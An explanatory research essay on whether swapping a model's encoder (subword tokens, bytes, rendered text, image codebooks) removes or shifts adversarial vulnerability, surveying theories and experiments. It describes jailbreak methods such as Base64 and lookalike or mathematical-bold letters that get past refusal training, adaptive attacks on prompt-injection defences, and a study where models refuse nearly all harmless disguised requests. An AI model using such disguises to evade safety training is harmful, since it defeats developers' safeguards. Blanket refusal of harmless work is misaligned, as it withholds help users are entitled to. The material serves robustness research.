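# Does changing a model's input representation remove adversarial vulnerability or move it?

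## Input representations, attack classes and what it means to remove a vulnerability

An input representation is the form in which text, an image or a sound reaches the learned layers of a machine-learning model. An earlier step, the encoder, turns the raw input into numbers, and the model computes only on those numbers. Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of such models to make errors on inputs that someone has altered to cause them, sometimes so slightly that a person would not notice. Many attacks work through the encoder, using a spelling that it splits in an unusual way or a faint pixel pattern that it amplifies. Replacing the encoder is therefore an obvious remedy, but whether this removes the vulnerability or only moves it depends on the encoder, the attack and what counts as removal.

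### How text becomes numbers

Most language models use a subword tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. In the usual pipeline, described in *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), each vocabulary entry has an integer ID that selects one row in a table of learned vectors, and the model receives only those vectors. A learning algorithm builds the vocabulary beforehand from a large body of text. Byte-Pair Encoding (BPE) starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches its set size. WordPiece also merges pairs, but picks the merge that most raises the likelihood of the training text. Unigram starts with a very large set of candidate pieces and discards the least useful ones. All three tend to give common words their own token and break rare words into fragments.

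Tokenizers differ in how they handle symbols outside their vocabulary. Eleven of the fourteen that Altıntaş and colleagues compared fall back on raw bytes. The WordPiece tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual model from Google, instead replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" marker. It does this to the correct Turkish form "ineğin" ("the cow's"), yet splits the misspelling "inekin" into two ordinary pieces.

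Character-level models process text one symbol at a time instead of using learned pieces. Byte-level models process the bytes in which computers store text, usually under the UTF-8 standard, which uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and two to four for most other characters. ByT5, a byte-level model from Google, needs a vocabulary of only 259 entries, but it produces longer sequences. Across five languages, Altıntaş and colleagues counted 5.79 tokens per word for ByT5 and 1.54 for mBERT.

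To reduce that computation, some byte-level models group bytes into patches and run the most compute-intensive part of the network once per patch. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru et al., 2024) compares three ways of drawing the boundaries. The crudest starts a new patch every k bytes, and another starts one after each space-like byte. The paper's own method trains a small byte-level language model to predict the next byte and measures its uncertainty as the entropy H(xᵢ) = −Σ p(v | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) log p(v | x₁…xᵢ₋₁), summed over all possible bytes v. It starts a new patch where H(xᵢ) exceeds a threshold, so hard-to-predict stretches get more computation. Unlike a token-based model, the resulting model has no fixed list of patches and keeps access to the bytes inside each one.

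Rendered-text models take images of text as input instead of character codes. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) introduced PIXEL, which has no vocabulary. It draws text as a strip 16 pixels high and up to 8,464 wide, cuts the strip into up to 529 squares, and feeds them to a vision transformer, a network built for images.

### One word, two spellings

An attacker can replace the "e" in "penguin" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same to a reader. The encoders produce the following.

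| Input form | "penguin" as typed | With a Cyrillic "е" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 7; the second is U+0065 | 7; the second is U+0435 |
| Bytes (UTF-8) | 7: 70 65 6E 67 75 69 6E | 8: 70 D0 B5 6E 67 75 69 6E |
| Subword tokens | one token, if the vocabulary holds the word | several fragments, or an "unknown" marker |
| Patches cut at space-like bytes | one patch | two, with the cut inside the Cyrillic letter |
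| Patches cut by entropy | boundaries where the next byte is hard to predict | boundaries after the swapped letter may move |
| Rendered image | seven letter shapes | nearly the same seven shapes, in most fonts |

The subword row changes most. A BPE tokenizer builds "penguin" through a series of merges, and the foreign letter blocks them, leaving "p" on its own and "nguin" to be built from whatever smaller pieces the vocabulary contains. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026), on a language that people write in both Latin and Cyrillic script, describes the same fragility, in which changing one character yields a completely different sequence of pieces. Swapping ordinary letters can also change the split. Altıntaş and colleagues show that changing one "t" to "d" in the Turkish word "saatteki" ("in the hour") takes the tokenizer of Google's Gemma-2 from "sa", "atte", "ki" to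 "saat", "de", "ki", a more sensible split even though the word is now misspelled.

Bytes change less, and more predictably, though byte-level models vary considerably. The space rule cuts inside the Cyrillic letter because it counts any byte as space-like unless it is a Latin letter, a digit or the continuation of a longer character, and the Cyrillic letter's first byte is none of these. With fixed-length patches, the extra byte shifts everything after it by one place. With entropy patching, each boundary depends only on the bytes before it, so no boundary up to the swapped letter can move. This isn't guaranteed with BPE, where a later letter can change how earlier text is split. Pagnoni and colleagues also add to each byte a learned vector for every group of three to eight bytes that ends there, so changing one byte affects every group that contains it.

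Standard text cleaning would not catch the swap. Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, defines normalisation forms that merge equivalent ones. NFKC, the most aggressive form in common use, turns a superscript 2 into a plain 2 but leaves the Cyrillic letter alone, because Unicode classifies it as a different letter, not a variant of the Latin one. *Data interference* (2025), a study of text-analysis software, found that even within the Latin script, NFKC converts only 86 of the 711 characters in the Latin Extended blocks. Ten of the fourteen tokenizers in *TokSuite* apply no normalisation.

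### How images become numbers

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images. Usually an image encoder such as OpenAI's CLIP turns the image into vectors, and a connecting layer adapts those vectors to the language model. Such an encoder is continuous, so a small change to a pixel moves the vectors slightly. An attacker with access to the weights can use calculus to compute the direction of that movement, which makes attacks easier.

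Discrete image tokenizers add a rounding step. In the notation of *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026), a network first maps the image to vectors h₁, …, h_T. The tokenizer then replaces each hᵢ with the nearest entry in a finite codebook e₁, …, e_K, and passes on the index qᵢ = argminₖ ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖. The codebook divides the space of vectors into cells. A change to hᵢ has no effect on the index if hᵢ stays inside its cell, but an equally small change that crosses a boundary gives a different index. Unlike BPE, this tokenizer contains a deep network, which can magnify a faint pixel change before the rounding, so the rounding may not absorb small attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues push the vectors away from their original positions before they are rounded, which requires neither the codebook nor the language model that uses the tokens.

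### The vocabulary of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The allowed modifications must be limited, since anyone can change a model's answer by submitting a different question. An attack class sets this limit by specifying, for each input x, the set A(x) of inputs that the attacker may submit in its place. For images, A(x) is often every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 4 steps out of 255. For text, it might be every string that swaps letters for lookalikes. That set can be large, as *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) counts 36,066 cross-script substitution pairs in Unicode. Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy after the attacker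 has picked from A(x), and attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Neither figure is very informative unless the attack class is stated.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections mainly target language models. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection puts instructions in material that the model should only process, such as a web page it is summarising, and the model follows them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by attacker and victim. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. NIST defines prompt injection more broadly, to include injections that the user types in.

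The distinction matters for encoders. When the lookalike "penguin" works, it is because the person and the model receive different things. A planted instruction in plain English doesn't depend on that difference, and bytes represent it as faithfully as tokens do. Changing the encoder therefore gives no obvious protection against planted instructions, unless the new representation also records where each piece of text came from.

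Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to each small change of input. A black-box attacker can only send queries and see the answers. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and designs the attack around it. Vassilev and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as part of the white-box category, but an attacker can be adaptive without white-box access. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows a defence's prompts and decision rules but has no access to its weights or gradients. Someone who learns that a service has switched from tokens to bytes is in a similar position, and can try something other than awkward token splits. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on one model and uses it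 on another. If it still works when the two models encode their inputs differently, the weakness cannot lie wholly in either encoder.

### Random changes and chosen ones

The same change to an input can be an accident or an attack. Of the 359 lookalike errors in the test set of *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, 184 were single-letter swaps of the "penguin" kind. Scanning software made these swaps by accident, whereas an attacker chooses which changes to make.

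An average-case test measures how often a model holds up on randomly changed inputs. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines average-case robustness as the probability that a prediction stays the same within a region around the input. A worst-case test searches A(x) for any input that makes the model fail. The two results can differ enormously. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, so the system would almost certainly look perfect under random testing, even though an attacker needs to find only one failure.

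*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) added artificial snow and other distortions to photographs. Random distortions barely affected image classifiers, but distortions optimised against the classifier caused confident errors, and light optimised snow did more damage than heavy random snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, found that a defence which attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against ordinary perturbations. An encoder may therefore score well on typos and blur while offering almost no resistance to an attacker.

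Many evaluations of language models fall between the two kinds of test. They replay a fixed list of old attacks, which are hostile but were not chosen to defeat the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

### Four things that can happen

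We can write the system as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the encoder and g is the learned model that takes its output. A developer who replaces φ with φ′ also trains a new model g′, because g cannot use the output of φ′. For a given attack class A, we distinguish four outcomes of this change.

One possible outcome is that the class is closed, meaning that no change in A can any longer turn a right answer into a wrong one. The surest way to close it is to use an encoder that maps x and every x′ in A(x) to the same representation. If φ′(x′) = φ′(x), then g′ returns the same output for both, whatever its weights. For example, an encoder that deletes zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen, closes the class of attacks that insert them. Replacing them with ordinary spaces would not work, because the spaces would split words. Establishing closure requires a proof or an exhaustive check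 of the encoder's outputs; a failed attack is not enough. Merging inputs also loses information. A table that replaces the Cyrillic "е" with the Latin one closes that swap for "penguin" but garbles Russian, and a model that receives the same representation for both letters cannot warn anyone about a web address that relies on the difference.

More often, the new representation would probably narrow the class. Some members of A(x) would still succeed, but fewer of them, or only with larger changes or more queries. The evidence for this is higher robust accuracy under an attack redesigned for φ′ and run with at least the old budget. Accuracy on unaltered inputs must also hold up, because an attacker can't cause an error on an input the model already gets wrong.

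In the third case, the vulnerability moves from class A to another class, B. Attacks from A succeed less often, while attacks from B that take similar effort and have the same goal succeed more often. For example, suppose fixed-length patches replace a subword tokenizer. A same-length misspelling such as "penquin", which might have split one token into several, now changes one byte in one patch. An extra space at the start of the document, which would barely have affected the tokenizer's output, now shifts the contents of every patch after it. An attacker who switched from misspellings to spaces might succeed as often as before. To show that the vulnerability has moved, a study has to test both classes of attack on both systems. Repeating only the old attacks on the new encoder would make the change look like a success, whether the vulnerability had narrowed or moved.

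Alternatively, the change may open a new attack class, B, without reducing vulnerability to A. For example, adding an image encoder to a text-only chatbot can give attackers pixels to perturb while leaving every text attack available. In this case, inputs from B that the old system could not receive, or handled without trouble, now cause failures, and attacks from A succeed at least as often as before. The new exposure depends on what the attacker controls. If a service renders users' text into images itself, users control only the characters. If it accepts images from users, they can set every pixel.

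All four comparisons are difficult in practice because g changes along with φ. Two commercial models with different tokenizers also differ in training data, size and many other ways, so a difference in their robustness is weak evidence about the encoder. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each with the same architecture, data sources and starting values, varying only the tokenizer. But the same number of training tokens covered 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 477 for XGLM, the model with the most compact encoding. They retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text and found that the unequal amounts did not explain the differences in robustness.

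## Theories of where adversarial vulnerability comes from, and what each predicts

How much a new encoder can reduce adversarial vulnerability depends on what causes it. If the cause is the encoder φ, replacing φ may remove the vulnerability. If the cause is the training data, or how the learned model g stores what it has learned, the vulnerability should return with any encoder that passes on the same information. Researchers haven't settled on an explanation, but four have substantial experimental support, and they lead to different predictions.

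### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are easy to attack because they behave too much like linear models, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. A linear model scores an input x by multiplying each of its numbers by a weight and adding the results, which gives w·x. If an attacker may change each number by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to move every number by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The shift grows with every number added to the input, even though the limit on each number stays the same.

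A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If every weight has size 0.02, then ‖w‖₁ is 3,072 × 0.02, or about 61. An attacker who can change each number by up to 8/255, a common limit in image experiments, can shift the score by about 61 × 0.031, or 1.9. In a model that turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic curve, that shift can raise the probability that the picture shows a cat from 29% to 73%. Each number contributes at most about 0.0006 to the shift. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only 0.035, about 55 times less, because most of the individual changes cancel out.

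Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues attacked them as if they were. They computed once how the error responds to each pixel, then moved every pixel by ε in the direction that increased the error. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, this crude attack made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of images. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. A radial basis function network, which gives confident answers only close to examples it has learned, still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the deep network. Both models received the same pixels, so the difference came from g, not φ.

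Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected the arithmetic in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Engineers start a network's weights at a size of roughly 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, because much smaller weights would make the signal fade from layer to layer. (The 0.02 above is close to 1/√3,072.) The attainable shift therefore grows like d × 1/√d, or √d, rather than d. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as the small one, so the attainable shift should be about 7 times as large.

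They proved this for a broad family of networks at the start of training, then tested trained networks in an experiment that comes close to a pure change of encoder. They enlarged the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a similar network on each version. Copying adds no information, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same, yet vulnerability rose with image size. Adversarial training, which at each step alters images to fool the current model and then trains it to classify them correctly, reduced this rise. Strong enough adversarial training eliminated it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

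A network could have avoided the problem by first averaging each block of copies, since an average of changes no larger than ε is also no larger than ε. Ordinary training evidently doesn't produce this solution, but adversarial training produces something like it. Shrinking the input can also have a drawback. On photographs that were truly high-resolution, adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better with the full images than with reduced ones.

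The strict version of the linear account is false. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and if the account held exactly, an image and its attacked copy would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path between them crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The account could still hold approximately, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a nearly one-to-one relation between the average steepness of a network's response and its vulnerability.

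On this account, an encoder's effect on vulnerability depends on how many numbers an attacker can change independently and how steeply the model responds to each. An encoder that increases the number of inputs should make the model more vulnerable unless training compensates. Users who control only the characters of a rendered text gain little from the number of pixels. The account explains much less about misspellings, which cause a few large jumps in a token sequence instead of thousands of tiny changes. It also gives little reason to expect protection from the rounding step in a discrete image tokenizer. Rounding makes the slope impossible to compute directly, but attackers have defeated earlier defences of that sort by attacking a smooth approximation.

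### Useful patterns that break easily

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explicitly attributed the vulnerability to the classifiers rather than the images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed it to the data. A classifier trained for accuracy will use any pattern, or feature, that predicts the label, including those too faint for people to see. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker replaces each x with the worst member of A(x). A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

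In their best-known experiment, they trained a network on labels that look wrong to a person. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class, altered the image imperceptibly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with the target. A picture that still obviously showed a dog might then carry the label "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. With targets chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, the new network got 87.9% right and the normally trained one 96.6%.

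The visible content of a randomly relabelled picture is almost unrelated to its label, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations. The researcher Gabriel Goh showed that a little visible information does leak through, and that a network can gain a small amount of accuracy from it. A variant of the experiment rules out this explanation by relabelling pictures with a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog becomes a "cat" and every cat a "ship". A network that relied on visible shapes would then systematically misclassify ordinary photographs. The network trained on these labels still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset.

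Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network responds to, then trained a new network on them by the ordinary method. The new network had good accuracy on the original test images both before and after attack. They had changed only the training data, not the encoder or the training method.

The account doesn't cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit useful but brittle patterns, and a network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim only that such patterns are enough to keep models vulnerable until training discourages their use.

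If this theory is right, an encoder that preserves information should barely change a model's vulnerability. Any pattern that a model could find in a text's tokens is also present in its bytes, although it may be easier to learn from one than from the other. An encoder that discards the pattern would help, but the model would also lose whatever accuracy the pattern provided. All of these experiments used images, but the definition applies equally to text, where it suggests an important exception. If A(x) contains lookalike swaps, the presence of the token "penguin" is a useful feature that a single Cyrillic letter destroys, while the drawn shape of the word survives. In that case the brittleness comes from the tokenizer, and rendering the text as an image should reduce it.

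### More features than dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues describe which patterns a network uses, but not how it stores them. Research on networks' internals suggests that they represent concepts as directions in a layer's activation space. These directions are also called features, in a different sense from the one above. A layer with n units has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, yet networks seem to represent many more than n concepts by letting the directions overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, works because few concepts are active at once, but the overlap causes interference. Activating feature i with strength aᵢ also produces a false reading of aᵢ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ on feature j, where ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ measures the overlap between the two directions. These false readings stay small on normal inputs, but an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so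 that their false readings add up on one target.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in a toy model where they could measure superposition exactly. The model compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. It represents more features when each one occurs more rarely. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks derived directly from the model's weights. The relation wasn't perfectly smooth, because gradient attacks became less effective at the point where features settle into exactly opposite pairs. To test the reverse direction, Gorton and Lewis trained the toy models adversarially, and features per dimension fell. In the pair of models they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice the interference of the robust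 one.

Nobody can yet directly control superposition in real networks, so for ResNet18, an image classifier, the researchers could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to the activations of each of several versions trained against attacks of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder tries to reconstruct an activation from a small number of learned features, which should be harder when more features overlap. Activations from the more robust versions were consistently easier to reconstruct. Attacks also activated extra features. In the last block, an attack with many gradient steps raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, though a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

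Gorton and Lewis could think of no way for reconstruction to improve except through reduced superposition, but the 2026 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points to untested confounds in the measure. For instance, a robust network's activations may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not any features overlap.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used superposition to predict the attacks themselves. In their synthetic task, first described in October 2025, each input number is evidence for one of several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. They showed that the best change for moving an input from class a to class b is proportional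 to Wᵀ(w_b − w_a), where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_a and w_b are the directions along which the network reads evidence for the two classes. Gradient attacks, which don't use this formula, produced changes in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

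The arrangement of the classes also determined whether attacks on one network worked on another. When the inputs were statistically independent, each training run arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between runs. Strong correlations in the data led every run to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. This high rate is consistent with a proof that networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation share their best attacks.

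The account explains less on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final step of several vision transformers. When the layer had 2 dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would disturb the eight classes not directly involved, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Some attacks still succeeded with 10 dimensions, so overlap between the classes can't be the main reason they worked. The correlation also rose without a narrow layer when weight decay, a routine technique that pulls a network's weights towards zero, reduced the effective number of dimensions. It went from 0.14 at 29 dimensions to 0.79 at 6. The paper claims that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

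*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) tries to link superposition to non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of toy model as Gorton and Lewis, but planted 30 strong features, designated robust, and 70 faint ones, designated non-robust. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of feature rarity tested, while a normally trained model kept all 100 at two of those levels. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves the model fewer features to store.

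The match is striking, but it partly follows from the task's design. The faint features were one-thirtieth as strong as the others, so leaving one out adds about 1/900 as much squared error. The toy task also has no labels, so the planted features are non-robust only in the sense that they are easy to drown out. Elimadi acknowledges that the set-up is an approximation.

Superposition occurs in the learned model, so changing φ affects it only indirectly. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, uses 4,096 dimensions to choose among more than 128,000 vocabulary entries, so the entries' directions cannot all be perpendicular. A byte-level model with 259 entries avoids that constraint, but it still has to represent words, names and meanings internally, and these far outnumber its dimensions. If superposition is the main cause, replacing tokens with bytes should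 leave most of the vulnerability in place, and widening the model should help more. Learned encoders such as CLIP are also networks, so they can add superposition of their own.

### Reading ability that outruns safety training

Jailbreaks need a different explanation, because the model often interprets the request correctly. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes. One is competing objectives, where the attacker writes a prompt that brings a model's training to be helpful into conflict with its training to be safe. The other, mismatched generalisation, is more relevant to encoders. A model learns to process many unusual forms of text during pretraining, but its safety training covers far fewer. It can therefore answer a request in one of the uncovered forms that it would refuse in plain form.

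Their main example was Base64, a standard scheme for writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When 32 harmful prompts were given in plain text, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer 3% of the time and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 never did. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, the rates were 34% and 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an on-topic answer only 3% of the time in Base64. Most of its other replies were unclear because it couldn't read the encoding, so its low rate wasn't a sign of better safety training. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models can acquire vulnerabilities that smaller ones are too limited to have, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

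Two details weaken the case. Encoding the request succeeded on its own between 0 and 16% of the time, depending on the model and the version of the attack, so the unfamiliar input form was only part of why the stronger version worked. Wei and colleagues also had to infer the gap in safety training from the models' behaviour, because they could not inspect either company's models.

Open models have since allowed a more direct test. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how far two models agree on which individual prompts break them. For models trained with the same safety data, the correlation on 2,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak collection was 0.85. Changing only the safety data lowered it to 0.39, probably because the removed data included WildJailbreak's own training examples. On 1,212 jailbreaks written by people, the correlation was still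 0.82 after the same change. Mismatched generalisation predicts this pattern, since protection weakened or shifted mainly where coverage had changed, even though the tokenizer stayed the same. However, the study tested only one alternative set of safety data, and the researchers added the split by prompt source after seeing the results.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a result that the account doesn't straightforwardly predict. They gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then in lookalike letters, inside a template that labeled the text as encoded. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

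| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, lookalike | Harmless, lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

If safety training simply failed to reach text written in lookalike letters, the models should have refused fewer harmful requests. Instead, refusals of these requests barely changed in three models and more than doubled in Mistral's model. The models lost some of their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and Llama lost it completely. A test that sent only harmful requests would have rated Llama the safest of the four. Zhang and colleagues also put ordinary text inside the same template and found that the template, rather than the lookalike letters, caused most of the loss in two of the models.

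Writing requests in Unicode's mathematical bold letters produced results closer to what Wei and colleagues described. Refusals of harmful requests fell to 59% for Llama and 44% for Tülu, while Mistral's model couldn't read the letters at all and refused everything. NFKC normalisation turns mathematical bold back into plain letters, so an encoder that applied it would block this disguise but not the lookalike one.

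Zhang and colleagues followed one model through the three stages of a published training recipe. The difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text, and from 20 to 46 in disguised text. Safety training carried over to disguised text, but the gap between plain and disguised text stayed about the same.

Other evidence is less direct. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attack techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined, and interprets the combinations as falling outside what safety training covered. But combining attacks may also increase the conflict between helpfulness and safety, so the result doesn't isolate the cause. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks using ciphers and less common languages often produce poor answers even when the model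 doesn't refuse, and warns that these attacks could become more dangerous as models get better at understanding such inputs.

If vulnerability comes from mismatched generalisation, the best encoder makes disguised requests resemble those the model learned to refuse. A rendered-text model should therefore also refuse requests written in lookalike spellings. It would gain nothing against Base64, which is as far from ordinary writing in pixels as in tokens. The prediction for byte-level models is uncertain. If they read altered spellings better than token-based models do, they will understand more disguised requests, and they will be safer only if their refusals generalise just as well.

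### Where the accounts conflict

Evidence supports both sides of the dispute over whether the classifier or the data causes adversarial vulnerability. Networks trained on the enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs were easier to attack even though the images contained no new information, so the data can't be the only cause. Nor can the classifier's design, since the rebuilt training images made networks more robust under ordinary training. Stevinson and colleagues take a middle position: the same pattern can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the network's answer.

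The linearity and superposition theories conflict more sharply over models whose features don't have to share dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a simple linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The model has only one output direction, so no other classes could interfere, but its error rate still rose from 1.6% to 99%. Stevinson and colleagues, by contrast, found no successful attacks once each class had its own dimension. This is probably because they recalculated the right answer after each change to the input, so a network that added up the evidence correctly could not be fooled. People don't judge a photograph by a weighted sum of its pixels, so attacks on image classifiers can succeed without superposition.

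The accounts also imply different places to intervene. Only the linearity account generally gives the encoder a direct role, through the number of inputs it exposes. The non-robust features account implies changing the training data, unless the encoder makes a pattern brittle. The superposition account implies changing the model's width and the statistics of what it learns. Mismatched generalisation is mainly about what safety training covers. It can be true alongside any of the others because it explains why a model complies with a request, not why it misreads an input.

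Mismatched generalisation is also the only one of the four theories whose main experiments used language models. The evidence for the other three comes from image classifiers and toy models, and little more than a count of dimensions links superposition to language models. None of these experiments replaced a language model's encoder while holding everything else fixed, so the theories' predictions for tokens, bytes and rendered text are extrapolations. Prompt injection in plain language fits none of the four well, because it depends on instructions and data sharing one channel.

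## What an encoding can guarantee by itself

The theories above depend on what a model learns, but some facts about an encoder φ hold regardless, because they follow from which inputs share a code. An encoder may give every input its own code, give many inputs the same code, or allow several codes for one input.

### Encoders that lose nothing

A one-to-one encoding φ cannot by itself rule out any class of attack. UTF-8 is one-to-one because different texts always produce different bytes. BPE is also one-to-one if it falls back on bytes and applies no normalisation, because joining the tokens restores the text. Suppose a model f makes an error on some altered input. Define a second model g(z) = f(φ⁻¹(z)), which decodes z and then applies f. Then g(φ(x)) = f(x) for every input x, so g makes the same errors on encoded text that f makes on the original. A model trained on bytes may still be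 more robust than one trained on tokens, but the gain must come from what the model learns.

An encoding that keeps all the information can also turn a small change into a large one. Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, calculated how far the effect of one added symbol can spread. For example, a tokenizer whose only merge joins "a" and "a" into "aa" cuts a row of eight a's into four pairs. With one more "a" in front, every cut falls one letter earlier in the original text, and a lone "a" remains at the end. The cuts would shift all along a longer row too, although the model receives only one extra token.

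GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 244 merges in its table that join a token to a copy of itself in this way, so a change at the start of a text can move token boundaries at any distance from it. Nidhögg's analysis leaves out an earlier step, in which GPT-2 cuts text into word-like pieces, and that step would stop most of these changes from spreading. Even without that step, adding text at the end can change the tokens of at most the last 129 symbols.

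### Several codes for one input

The seven letters of "penguin" have six gaps between them, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to cut the word if the vocabulary holds all the pieces. A tokenizer always produces the same one, but the model will accept any of them, and *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) exploits this. For a fixed g, extra codes can't raise worst-case accuracy, because they give the attacker more to choose from. The danger depends on access, since users can't choose the cuts if a service accepts only text and tokenizes it itself.

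Unicode creates a similar choice in ordinary text. The letter "é" can be a single character, U+00E9, or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, U+0301. The two look the same on screen, but a byte-level model receives two bytes for the first and three for the second. Normalisation is a many-to-one encoder that removes this choice. The mildest common form, NFC, breaks each character into a base letter and its marks, puts the marks in a fixed order and recombines them. It makes any two strings that Unicode defines as canonically equivalent identical, so an attacker gains nothing by switching between them, whatever model follows. The only information lost is which spelling the writer's software used.

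NFKC merges more characters than NFC and therefore discards more information. It also replaces full-width letters, joined letters such as "ﬁ", circled numbers and superscripts with plain equivalents. This prevents attackers from using those swaps, but it also turns 2⁵ into 25, so the model can no longer tell 2⁵, which is 32, from 25. Lookalikes are even harder to handle. Unicode publishes a separate table of them, which is meant for comparing names, not for processing text. The table treats "m" as equivalent to "rn", so "modem" and "modern" get the same code.

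### Merging words with their typos

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) automatically builds a list of which misspellings belong with which words, because no standard defines one. The attacker may make one typo in every word of a sentence by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters, but may not change a word's first or last letter. Under these rules, the four words "the movie was miserable" have 431,842,320 variants. The encoder groups words and their typos into clusters and replaces each word with its cluster's code. An ordinary classifier, here Google's BERT, then trains on the codes.

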